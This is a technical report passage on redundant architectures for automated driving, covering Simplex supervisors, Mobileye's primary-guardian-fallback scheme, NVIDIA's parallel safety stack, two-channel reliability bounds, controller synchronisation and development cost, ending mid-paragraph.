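Car and technology companies have tried several approaches. The Autonomous, a network of companies and researchers that TTTech Auto started in 2019, compared designs for cars whose drivers may temporarily look away from the road. Fraunhofer IKS's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises the network's 2023 report, which divides the designs into three groups. A monolithic design has one driving system, a symmetric design has several channels with the same job (for example, three that vote), and an asymmetric design gives its channels different jobs.

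The working group rated the designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and how safely they behave when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short. The highest-rated designs combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. This arrangement can keep the car driving after a fault. It also lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement among the parts, so the doer doesn't have to meet it alone.

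These ratings are qualitative judgements, so they don't show how much safer an asymmetric design is or how capable the fallback must be. The requirement in the summary is "at the very least" reduced driving ability for a limited time, which is close to what Törngren and colleagues propose. The working group identified independence between the parts as a key difficulty, and chose how to argue for it as a topic for further work.

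### NVIDIA's second driving stack

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz put two complete sets of driving software, or stacks, into the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end neural network, which learns to turn sensor data into a driving plan as a single task, does the core driving. NVIDIA's "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES technology show in January 2026 that the car runs both stacks in parallel. When confidence in the current situation is low, he said, a component called the policy and safety evaluator hands control to the "simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, 2026).

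A Simplex supervisor checks whether the safety controller could still recover, regardless of how confident the AI is. A rule based on the AI's confidence can hand over control much earlier, for example at the start of an unfamiliar roadworks site, but it can miss mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

The classical stack took six to seven years to build, according to Stellar Moments (2026), an online summary of Huang's speech, although NVIDIA's announcement of the system gives no figure. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Huang as saying that the whole effort with Mercedes-Benz took several thousand people and at least five years. Those figures cover both stacks and everything around them.

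Six to seven years is probably too high an estimate for a safety controller alone. NVIDIA had been working on self-driving cars for eight years by then, and it would have needed conventional driving software for much of that time whether or not that software later became a backup. Still, judging by that figure, building a second system that can actually drive seems to be a large project.

The CLA doesn't show whether such a system is necessary, because the car also has a human driver. NVIDIA calls the system "enhanced level 2", and Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, called it "a very sophisticated level two system". At Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over, which includes getting the car out of a tunnel if both stacks fail there.

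For robotaxis, which have no human driver, NVIDIA describes rule-based guardrails around the AI, with their own perception and safety functions such as automatic emergency braking. These functions are closer to a safety controller that brakes the car than to a second system that can drive it.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, starts from a problem with voting. If three systems each decide whether to brake, two of them must agree. If each one reports where the lane is, all three may give different answers and there is no majority. The scheme that Mobileye (2024) uses instead has three parts:

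- The primary is a self-driving system that proposes a path.
- The fallback is another self-driving system that proposes its own path.
- The guardian checks whether the primary's path is valid, but doesn't propose one.

The car follows the primary's path if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise follows the fallback's. The primary and the fallback have unequal roles but comparable capabilities, so this design is the closest of these to having two equally capable systems.

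Mobileye also gives the end-to-end network a different role than NVIDIA does. In the slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe direct control by such a network as only an additional, less reliable component. They doubt that end-to-end driving alone can go long enough between failures.

Their slides state a theorem about the scheme. If each part fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the whole scheme fails with a probability of order ε². Listing the possible failures gives the exact figure:

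| Parts that fail | Path the car follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | Fallback's, because the guardian rejects the primary | Safe |
| Guardian only | Fallback's, because the guardian rejects a good path | Safe |
| Fallback only | Primary's | Safe |
| Primary and guardian | Primary's, because the guardian accepts a bad path | Unsafe |
| Primary and fallback | Fallback's | Unsafe |
| Guardian and fallback | Fallback's, because the guardian rejects a good path | Unsafe |
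| All three | Primary's, because the guardian accepts a bad path | Unsafe |

The scheme fails when two or more of its three parts fail. Each pair fails with probability ε², and there are three pairs, so the scheme fails with probability at most 3ε². (This bound counts three times the case in which all three parts fail, so the exact probability is 3ε² − 2ε³.) If each part fails in one situation in 1,000, the scheme fails in about three in a million.

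The parts don't have to be equally reliable. Suppose the primary fails with probability *p* and the fallback with probability *f*. The guardian accepts a bad path with probability *m* and rejects a good one with probability *r*. The scheme then fails with a probability of at most

pm + pf + rf.

Take a primary that fails in one situation in 10,000, and a fallback that is a hundred times worse and fails in one in 100. The guardian misses one bad path in 1,000. The result depends on how often it rejects good ones:

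| Failures per million situations | Guardian rejects 1 good path in 100 | Guardian rejects 1 good path in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and guardian (pm) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Primary and fallback (pf) | 1 | 1 |
| Guardian and fallback (rf) | 100 | 1 |
| Total | about 101 | about 2 |

The primary controller alone would fail 100 times per million. Adding the fallback makes the car almost 50 times safer if there are few false alarms. With many false alarms, the car is no safer than with the primary alone, because it keeps switching unnecessarily to a fallback that drives poorly.

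How capable the safety controller must be depends heavily on how often the guardian puts it in charge. In Musau and colleagues' tests with a real model car, the safety controller drove at least 74% of the time. A safety controller that drives that often has to be good enough to be the main driver.

### What a simple second channel is worth

Nuclear engineers faced a similar choice in the early 1990s. The Sizewell B power station in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor had to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers could hope it has no design faults.

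Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much this simplicity is worth. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so the complex channel must fail and the simple one must be imperfect.
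2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. A failure of the complex channel on one particular demand doesn't make it more or less likely.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system fails with a probability of at most p_A × p_B.

In a Simplex design, the AI is the complex channel, and the supervisor, its sensors and the safety controller together form the simple one. If the AI fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the chance that both channels fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million.

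The 1% is the chance that the safety controller's design has a fault, not the share of demands on which it fails. Suppose a hundred companies each develop a safety controller with equal care. Ninety-nine of the designs are perfect, and the other has a fault that, in the worst case, appears whenever its AI fails. One in a million is the average chance of failure across all hundred companies. For the company with the faulty design, it would be one in 10,000, and every car it sold would have the same fault.

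This bound doesn't help if the second channel is another AI driver. That driver is sure to fail on some demands, however rare, so its probability of being imperfect is 1, and multiplying the first AI's failure rate by 1 leaves it unchanged. The pair may still be much safer than either driver alone, but this argument can't prove it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise restrict the multiplication to special cases in which the second channel is simple enough that it could be perfect.

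### Limits of the multiplication

Some causes can defeat both channels at once, such as a shared sensor or a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability *C* for these, which makes the bound approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the recommended limit for such claims in British civil nuclear systems. In their example, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With the AI from the example above, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the product of p_A and p_B. Making that AI ten times more reliable would lower the total by only 8%, so the effort would be better spent on removing common causes.

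A 2005 incident shows how a common cause can disable a simple monitor. In February of that year, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between the tanks, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate monitor measured the fuel levels, but the warning system passed on its alarm only if both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

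The monitor had worked correctly, but other software could override it based on a wrong assessment of the main system's health. A car would have the same weakness if its supervisor could act only after the AI had reported a fault.

To be perfect, the channel must also correctly handle every demand it may face. The proof for the lidar detector of Bansal and colleagues assumes clear air, so the detector is not a candidate for perfection in fog. If one demand in 1,000 occurs in fog and the AI fails on 1% of those, fog adds at most 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. The manufacturer has to add this to the bound or keep the car out of fog.

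The probability that a channel is imperfect is also difficult to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a carefully verified channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience making such estimates. They consider random testing of the complex channel feasible down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴.

The bound's most important assumption for the question of equal ability is that either channel can bring the system to a safe state. A reactor meets this assumption because it can be shut down at any time. For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby analyse monitors that disconnect a faulty component, and they point out that losing the component's function may itself be dangerous, so another system has to replace it. A braking channel has the same limitation in a tunnel, which is a bad place to stop even if the brakes work perfectly.

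### Why complex systems fail together

Two complex systems could still be very safe together if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Rushby explain why they usually aren't, even when separate teams build them. Some situations are harder than others, and a failure of one system is a sign that the situation is probably hard for the other as well. The probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

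where p₁ and p₂ are the systems' average failure probabilities and θ₁ and θ₂ are their failure probabilities in a particular situation. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two rise and fall together.

Suppose each driving system fails in a tenth of the hardest 1% of situations and in no others. Both then fail together in 1% × 10% × 10%, or one situation in 10,000. As with the obstacle and lane detectors in the previous section, this is a hundred times as often as multiplying their average failure rates predicts. Under the same assumption, Mobileye's scheme with three such parts would fail in about 280 situations per million instead of three, so it would be less than four times as safe as a single system.

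*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s. They had 27 students at two American universities write programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it through a million more and compared its results with those of an already well-tested program.

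Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 tests, according to the calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with the others.

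Knight and Leveson warned against generalizing from their experiment, which used one small problem. Their result means that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless. Airbus has used differently designed software in its flight controls for decades, and Littlewood and Rushby know of no critical failure in those systems.

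Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found both effects. The agents wrote programs to the same specification, and 48 of these were tested on a million inputs. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times, about two thirds less. If the failures had been independent, the 3ε² formula, which also applies to a majority vote, would have given less than one failure per million inputs.

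Driving systems may have more or less in common than these programs. Two neural networks trained on similar recordings would lack examples of the same rare events. NVIDIA's two stacks work by different methods, which should make them less likely to fail together, but low sun and heavy spray make driving harder for almost any design.

The only direct way to find out whether the two systems fail independently is to count how often they fail together. To show with 95% confidence that they do so in fewer than one situation in a million, a manufacturer would need to observe about three million representative situations without a joint failure. Aviation requires much lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at those rates.

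A manufacturer whose car needs a capable fallback in tunnels can still put a simple, verified braking channel underneath it. Littlewood and Rushby's bound then applies to collisions that braking can prevent, whether the AI or the fallback is driving. For the risk of stopping in the tunnel, the manufacturer has to rely on test results for the fallback.

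## What must be kept synchronised between the two controllers?

The AI and the safety controller don't have to agree on a command, but the supervisor can compare them and switch between them smoothly only if they match in four other respects:

| What can drift apart | What goes wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the sensor data | The same lorry appears in two different places | A common clock and timestamps |
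| Picture of the surroundings | The supervisor rejects a safe path | Sharing or comparing the pictures |
| Internal state of the controllers | The car jolts when control changes | Keeping the standby controller up to date |
| Current plan or mode | One controller goes left around an obstacle and the other goes right | Making the choice in one place |

### The age of the data

A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 metres in 0.1 seconds. If its measurement of the gap to a stationary obstacle is 0.1 seconds old, the true gap is 2 metres shorter. If the obstacle is an oncoming car at the same speed, the gap is 4 metres shorter.

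The supervisor can allow for old data if it has the data's age. In the braking car example, data that is 0.1 seconds old extends the time the supervisor must cover from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which increases the required gap from 48.5 to 51.4 metres.

A timestamp gives the data's age only if the sensor's clock agrees with the supervisor's. If two clocks drift apart by 50 microseconds every second, which is plausible for cheap quartz clocks, they differ by 0.18 seconds after an hour. If the sensor's clock is ahead, old data looks fresh, and the supervisor overestimates the gap by 3.6 metres.

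Differences in data age also cause false alarms. Suppose a lorry crosses the road at 10 m/s and the AI plans to pass just behind it. If the supervisor's data is 0.1 seconds older than the AI's, the lorry appears a metre further back, and the AI's path seems to hit it.

### Kopetz's architecture and the common clock

In time-triggered communication, computers send their messages at times the designers fixed in advance, instead of whenever something happens. Kopetz and Bauer, in *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, describe a system in which every computer has access to a common time of known precision, even if some components fail. One advantage is that errors show up quickly. If a message doesn't arrive when it is due, the receiver can treat the sender as faulty. In a system that sends messages only when something changes, silence could also mean that nothing has changed.

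Hermann Kopetz later proposed an architecture for self-driving cars. Trustmotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* summarises it. Like Mobileye's scheme, it has a primary, a fallback and a monitor, but this monitor checks the fallback's speed and steering commands as well as the primary's. A fourth part, the decision system, chooses between the two sets of commands. The actuators accept one set per cycle.

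The primary, the fallback and the monitor are separate fault-containment units, so a fault in one should not spread to the others. If a single chip in the primary breaks, the whole primary counts as faulty and is assumed capable of sending any message. The decision system has stricter requirements and consists of two units that can fail only in limited ways, for example because each runs its program on two processors and compares the results.

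In the summary, Wilfried Steiner of the technology company TTTech reports that an exhaustive search of the possible failure scenarios showed the architecture to be safe. The search covered an abstract model of the four parts, so it doesn't show that a particular monitor can recognise a dangerous path.

A patent on which Kopetz is a co-inventor adds the timing. Poledna, Niedrist and colleagues (2019), in *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system*, use the common clock to trigger all the sensors at the same moment and to make the channels deliver their planned paths almost simultaneously. With a cycle of 100 milliseconds, a schedule for Kopetz's four parts might look like this:

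1. At 0 milliseconds, all the sensors take a measurement.
2. By 70 milliseconds, the primary and the fallback have sent their commands.
3. By 80 milliseconds, the monitor has checked both.
4. At 90 milliseconds, the decision system forwards one set to the actuators.

All the commands then refer to the same moment. They still reach the actuators 90 milliseconds after that moment, which at 20 m/s means 1.8 metres of travel. Because this delay is the same in every cycle, engineers can include it in the safety margin.

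### When the AI is late

Such a schedule needs a time limit for every calculation, but a neural network's run time can vary on ordinary hardware. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, measured run times on a one-tenth-scale car controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer. A cycle took about 80 milliseconds on average with either a neural network or a conventional lane-following program in control, and about 130 milliseconds when the computer ran both and combined their commands. The times varied widely with the computer's workload and with its temperature, since it slowed itself down above 70°C.

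The car's software gives every camera image a sequence label. Both controllers return the label with their steering command, and a decision program combines two commands only if their labels match. This ensures that both commands are based on the same image, but it makes the program wait for the slower controller. In a Simplex design that would be dangerous, because a software crash in the AI controller could hold up the safety controller too.

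The supervisor needs a deadline after which it goes ahead without the AI. If it waits up to 200 milliseconds, a car moving at 20 m/s travels up to 4 metres in that time, so the data is out of date. But if the deadline is too early, every slow calculation triggers a false alarm. One compromise is to have the AI send a path for the next few seconds instead of a single command. If its next path is late, the car can follow the rest of the last path that passed the safety check, as in Black-Box Simplex.

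Ramakrishna and colleagues adjusted the car's speed instead. They divided the shortest distance in which the car could still turn safely, 9 centimetres on their track, by the current cycle time. This allows 0.69 m/s at 130 milliseconds and 0.64 m/s at 140 milliseconds. The formula uses the current cycle time to estimate the next, so the speed may be too high if the next cycle takes longer.

### Two pictures of the same road

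Even if their clocks are perfectly synchronised, the AI and the supervisor may estimate different positions for the same obstacle. A supervisor with its own simple, verifiable perception usually locates obstacles less precisely, so it has to leave more room around them.

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, analyse the false alarms that result. In their design, the monitor uses its own sensor data to work out the free space, the area where the car can drive without hitting anything. A separate checker accepts the AI's path only if all of it lies inside the monitor's free space. Otherwise, the checker blocks the path and a backup system takes over.

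Suppose a parked van leaves a gap 3 metres wide, and the car is 2 metres wide. The AI keeps at least 0.1 metres from the van, and the monitor requires 0.4 metres. The AI plans to pass at a distance of 0.3 metres, which is safe, but the monitor rejects the path. If the backup controller then brakes hard, the vehicle behind may hit the car, so a false alarm can itself be dangerous.

Mehmed and colleagues solve this by sending the monitor's free space to the AI channel before the AI plans its path. The AI then plans within the area that both channels classify as free, which is 2.6 metres wide in the example. It moves the path a little further from the van, and the checker accepts it. The ride may become less comfortable because the AI has to keep to the monitor's larger margins.

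### What the k-induction proof shows

Mehmed and colleagues checked the design with k-induction, a generalised form of mathematical induction. The software first shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps, then that whenever it has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. An expert built the model and the proof in less than a month, and a computer then checked the proof in seconds.

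The proof compares the real system with an ideal one that never fails. It assumes that at most one of three parts is faulty at a time: the AI channel, the monitor's perception or the checker. The AI channel may fail in any way, but a faulty checker must fail silently, which means that it blocks every path instead of letting a bad one through. These are the possible results:

| What fails | What reaches the actuators |
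|---|---|
| Nothing | The ideal path |
| The AI proposes an unsafe path | Nothing, so the backup takes over |
| The AI proposes a wrong but acceptable path | The AI's path |
| The monitor's free space leaves no usable path | Nothing, so the backup takes over |
| The monitor's free space is wrong but leaves a usable path | Another safe path |
| The checker | Nothing, so the backup takes over |

Mehmed and colleagues found the third case unexpectedly, when the software produced a counterexample to an earlier version of the claim. They argued for the last case informally instead of including it in the model.

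The main result is that the checker never blocks a correct AI path unless the monitor is faulty. Without the exchange, a similar proof would require assuming that the monitor accepts every correct path. Differences in sensors, algorithms and clocks make that assumption unrealistic.

The new version still makes a strong assumption, because its model defines a working AI channel as one that can find a path inside both free spaces. If the gap beside the van were only 2.3 metres wide, the AI's margin would leave 2.2 metres, enough for the car, but the monitor's would leave 1.9, which is too little. No path would satisfy both, although neither channel was broken. The exchange therefore prevents false alarms only where the road is wide enough for the less precise channel. The proof also does not cover missed detections, in which the monitor accepts an unsafe path.

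### What the exchange does to independence

The monitor sends the free space it detects to the AI but receives nothing back, so a mistake in the AI's perception can't affect the check. The AI keeps only the part that it has also found to be free, so a faulty monitor can't lead it into an obstacle it has detected. Synergistic Simplex takes a greater risk by also letting the safety layer use some of the AI's outputs.

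The exchange makes some faults harder to notice. Suppose the AI misses a parked car that the monitor detects. Without the exchange, the checker would reject the AI's path, and engineers could investigate. With it, the AI avoids the parked car because the monitor has already removed that area from the free space. Engineers then have to run a separate comparison of the two free spaces to find out that the AI's perception is getting worse.

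Faults can also spread through a connection between two channels. If the monitor sent a malformed message that crashed the AI's planner, one fault would disable both channels, and the car would depend entirely on the backup. *Coopetition as Enabler for Safe Self-Driving Cars* (Steiner, 2021) listed questions that an industry working group still had to answer, including what information fault-containment regions may exchange.

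In a second patent (Poledna, Niedrist and colleagues, 2020), several channels each build a model of the surroundings, and a simple program merges these into one before any planning starts. Every planner uses the merged model, so the planners can't disagree about where the van is, but an error in the merging program would affect them all. The patent requires this program to be simple enough to verify or test thoroughly, which may be difficult if it has to decide whether two blurred shapes are one cyclist or two.

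### Letting the channels check each other

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for cars with several complete driving systems, called channels. Each channel keeps its own picture of the surroundings. In cross-channel analysis, the system evaluates each channel's picture and planned path against those of the others. It combines the results with ordinary fault detection into a safety score for each channel, and an arbiter uses the scores to choose which channel drives.

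Suppose channel A misses a pedestrian whom channel B detects. A's path looks safe in A's picture but hits the pedestrian in B's. B's path avoids the pedestrian and is safe in both pictures, so the arbiter should choose B's path. The comparison would be the same if B had detected a pedestrian who wasn't there. Choosing B's path would still be the cautious decision, but the car would brake unnecessarily.

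Fu and colleagues designed the method for functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but isn't good enough, such as when it fails to predict that a pedestrian will cross. They examined more than 2,500 disengagements from California's 2021 reports, which record when automated driving ended during road tests. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults such as broken hardware.

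Fu and colleagues also ran three driving systems, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated scenario. The results suggested that switching to another system at the right moment, even a less advanced one, could sometimes help. These tests were open-loop, so the systems' commands didn't affect what happened next. The team left testing the cross-channel analysis itself, in simulation and on the road, to future work.

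### How many false alarms are tolerable?

A supervisor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car has one about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars on the road at once has one about every 100 seconds.

The supervisor can wait for three alarms in a row before it intervenes. The error that causes a false alarm, such as too wide a margin around a parked van, is often still there 0.1 seconds later, so false alarms can come three in a row, which would almost never happen if they were independent. If each false alarm has an even chance of repeating at the next check, a quarter of them last for three checks, and the supervisor still intervenes unnecessarily about once every 111 hours.

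Waiting for two more checks takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. The safety theorem adds slightly more than that to the required gap, because the AI may accelerate during the wait. For the braking car, the gap grows from 48.5 to 54.4 metres.

The rule also delays some correct interventions by more than 0.2 seconds. If the supervisor detects a real obstacle in 90% of checks, independently each time, there is only a 73% chance that its first three checks all detect it. Engineers can't include the delay in the safety proof unless they can guarantee how soon three consecutive alarms will occur. Reducing the false alarms at their source, as Mehmed and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

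### The internal state of a standby controller

Many controllers use information from earlier cycles. They may estimate the car's speed from a series of measurements, or add up past errors to correct a steady deviation. If such a controller has been idle, its estimates are out of date when it takes over.

Running the fallback controller in the background keeps its estimates current but can cause integrator windup, where the controller accumulates error while the AI is driving. Suppose the fallback is set to hold 20 m/s in a tunnel, but the AI drives at 18 m/s because of traffic. The fallback adds up the 2 m/s error over time, and after a minute the sum is 120 metres. If it multiplies this sum by 0.05 per second squared to calculate its correction, it will command an extra 6 m/s² of acceleration as soon as it takes over.

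With a warm standby, the second controller runs all the time and receives the current sensor data, but its commands don't reach the actuators. To prevent windup, it also needs the commands the car carries out, so it can adjust its running total to match them.

Bumpless transfer makes the standby controller's first command equal to the AI's last one. If the AI was steering 3 degrees to the left and the standby's response to the current error is 1 degree, the software sets the standby's accumulated part to 2 degrees, so the steering stays where it was. The standby then gradually moves the steering to the angle it calculates.

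This works well when control returns to the AI, or when a computer fails while the car is driving normally. It is the wrong method when the AI's last command was dangerous. If the AI was accelerating towards a wall, the safety controller has to brake at once, even if that throws the passengers forward. The accumulated errors are also part of the state that the safety proof has to cover, so resetting them to a known value at every takeover makes the proof easier.

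### Blending the commands

For some machines, any sudden change is a problem. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite a pacemaker with a Simplex design, in which a switch could make the heart rate jump from 65 to 120 beats a minute and leave the patient dizzy. They propose a weighted Simplex, which mixes the two commands:

command = w × (AI's command) + (1 − w) × (safety controller's command).

In an ordinary Simplex architecture, the weight *w* is always 1 or 0. On a model car, a learning program set *w* in steps of 0.05. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for driving fast and staying between the lane markings. It gave the neural network 95% of the weight on straight sections and 80% in bends.

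At 0.65 m/s with blended steering, the car left the track 3 times in ten laps. In an earlier test that counted only the bends, the car left the track 8 times with the neural network alone and 10 times with the conventional program alone. Blending improved the driving, but the conventional program wasn't a verified safety controller, and at this speed it was worse than the network.

Blending also removes the usual safety guarantee, because the proof assumes that the safety controller's command reaches the actuators unchanged. Suppose the AI in the braking car commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the safety controller commands braking at 5 m/s². With the weights that the model car used in bends, the car would still accelerate, at 0.6 m/s². Even with the weights reversed, it would brake at only 3.6 m/s² and need 55.6 metres to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 40. Blending steering commands can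 be worse, because if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging the two sends the car straight into it.

Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate occasionally breaking a limit. A supervisor could keep the guarantee by checking the blended command as if it came from the AI and giving the safety controller full control if the command fails the check. It could also change the weights gradually, if it starts early enough. Moving from the AI's acceleration to full braking over half a second would increase the braking car's required gap from 48.5 to about 56 metres.

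### Agreeing on a plan and a mode

Poledna and colleagues use the example of a boulder in the road. Passing it on either side may be correct, so two channels can choose different sides, and a vote between them then fails even though both are working. If the AI has already started to go left and a fallback with a plan to go right takes over, the car may swerve back in front of the boulder.

Their 2019 patent moves such choices out of the complex software. Each channel proposes several paths and rates them, so both lists can include passing on the left and on the right. A simple program, the decider, picks a path on which at least two channels agree. If it finds none, it can use a separate channel that brings the car to a safe place such as the roadside. The decider runs on three computers, and the actuators follow the majority. This vote works because all three run the same simple program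 on the same inputs and should give identical answers. The decider would also need to store which side it chose, so that it doesn't switch sides halfway past the boulder.

The parts of the car also have to agree on which controller is in charge. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design that has two channels, both able to drive, and has one normal mode and three fallback modes. The switching logic is spread over several control units. If these units disagreed, the brakes might follow one channel while the steering followed the other. The design has a time limit for a takeover, after which the car carries out an emergency operation such as slowing down.

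The research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025) uses a central watchdog, a program that checks whether the other parts are still working. Each drive module sends its status to the watchdog. If a module reports an error, or an important message is late, the watchdog signals all the modules to stop together. A module also stops by itself if its commands no longer arrive, so it doesn't keep running when it loses its connection to the watchdog. The other modules may then keep driving until the watchdog detects the problem, so the length of the time limit matters.

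Coordinating a switch can take longer than deciding to switch. *Guardauto* (2020) describes a protection system for self-driving vehicles that has no central controller. Its units send each other regular messages and change to a protective state one after another. When a failure affected three units, they took about 1.5 seconds to finish switching. In another test, four affected units took 2.7 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 54 metres in that time, which alone is more than the braking car's required gap. Faster messages would reduce the delay, but a supervisor's safety margin has to include any delay that remains.

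### Modules that must switch together

A robot may have one Simplex design for choosing destinations and another for steering. Two designs that are each safe alone can still fail when combined. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues) studies a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery is low, the mission planner's safety controller sends it back to the last power station it visited. This works only if the steering module takes a route that the battery can cover, and that module's unverified controller might take a longer one.

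Phan and colleagues give each module a contract stating what the module assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. The steering module's safety controller guarantees that driving back to the station will use no more energy than the rover has used since leaving it. The mission planner must therefore turn the rover back before the remaining energy falls below the amount used. If the rover left with 100 units, it must turn back while it still has at least 50, plus some allowance for the time until the next check.

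The steering module's unverified controller doesn't give this guarantee. When the mission planner switches to its safety controller, the steering module has to switch as well, even if it has detected no danger. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching.

Contracts also make the proof smaller. If each of *n* modules can use either of two controllers, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten modules. With contracts, engineers can check each module separately and then show that every assumption matches another module's guarantee.

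The proof assumes that calculations take no time and that modules receive new information immediately. In a real rover, the steering module might switch a moment after the mission planner. A delay of half a second would hardly affect the battery, but it would matter a great deal in a car whose braking and steering must switch together.

### Vehicles that share a safety limit

Separate vehicles usually can't rely on a common supervisor. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, each robot has its own supervisor and safety controller and switches independently. But keeping two robots apart depends on what both of them do.

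Suppose two robots are approaching each other with a closing speed Δv, and each can brake at a rate *a*. The gap then closes at a rate that falls by 2*a* every second, so they need a distance of

Δv²/(4a) + d

to stay at least *d* apart. In the simulations, *a* was 5, *d* was 2 and each robot's top speed was 2.5, so two robots approaching at full speed need a distance of 3.25. If only one of them braked and then backed away at the same rate while the other kept coming, the distance between them would shrink to 0.75.

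Each safety controller therefore has to do its share without waiting for an agreement. At any moment, the safety limit for two neighbouring robots has the form

P·u₁ + Q·u₂ ≤ b,

where u₁ and u₂ are their accelerations and P, Q and b depend on their positions and speeds. The design replaces this with two separate limits, P·u₁ ≤ b/2 and Q·u₂ ≤ b/2. If each robot keeps to its own limit, the sum is also within the shared one. This excludes some safe combinations, such as one robot braking hard so that the other doesn't have to. A robot still under its unverified controller doesn't have to follow these limits, but its supervisor switches before the worst possible commands in the next step could make the situation unrecoverable.

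In a simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock, the robots repeatedly came too close to each other without the supervisors, but never with them. The safety controllers were in charge only about 2.5% of the time. The flock also settled into a stable formation after 18 seconds instead of 40.

The proof assumes that all the robots make their decisions at the same moment and measure their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately. If the data were 0.1 seconds old, two robots approaching each other at full speed would be 0.5 units closer than their supervisors calculated. The developers write that they can relax the first assumption, but they have not done so in the proof, and they have not yet tried the design on physical robots.

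## What does the second system cost?

A Simplex architecture requires engineers to develop and verify a safety controller and a supervisor, both of which need processors and sensors. Someone also has to check the arrangement again whenever the AI or the vehicle changes. Switching takes time, and researchers have measured the delays on several small machines. Hardly any financial figures are public, so the argument about development cost rests mainly on a model that Sha published in 2001.

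### Development and verification

A safety controller can be small, but engineers have to develop it to a much stricter standard than most software. Meeting the aviation software standard DO-178B is generally expensive, according to a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

No carmaker appears to have published what a verified braking controller and its supervisor cost by themselves, and the other available figures are for work of a different scope. The proof by Mehmed and colleagues took one expert less than a month, but it covered only an abstract model, not working code. NVIDIA's second driving stack reportedly took six to seven years, but it does far more than a braking controller.

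Even simple code needs careful checking. *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vivekanandan) describes a drone whose safety controller used a standard control method. A tool generated the code from a graphical model to avoid programming mistakes, but the first version of the model still divided by zero, though only for certain sensor readings.

### Sha's model of a fixed budget

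Sha (2001) questioned the widely held belief that diverse software is more robust. Lecture slides based on Sha's own, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, start from three assumptions. Complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first ones, and every project has a limited budget. The slides use a formula that fits the first two:

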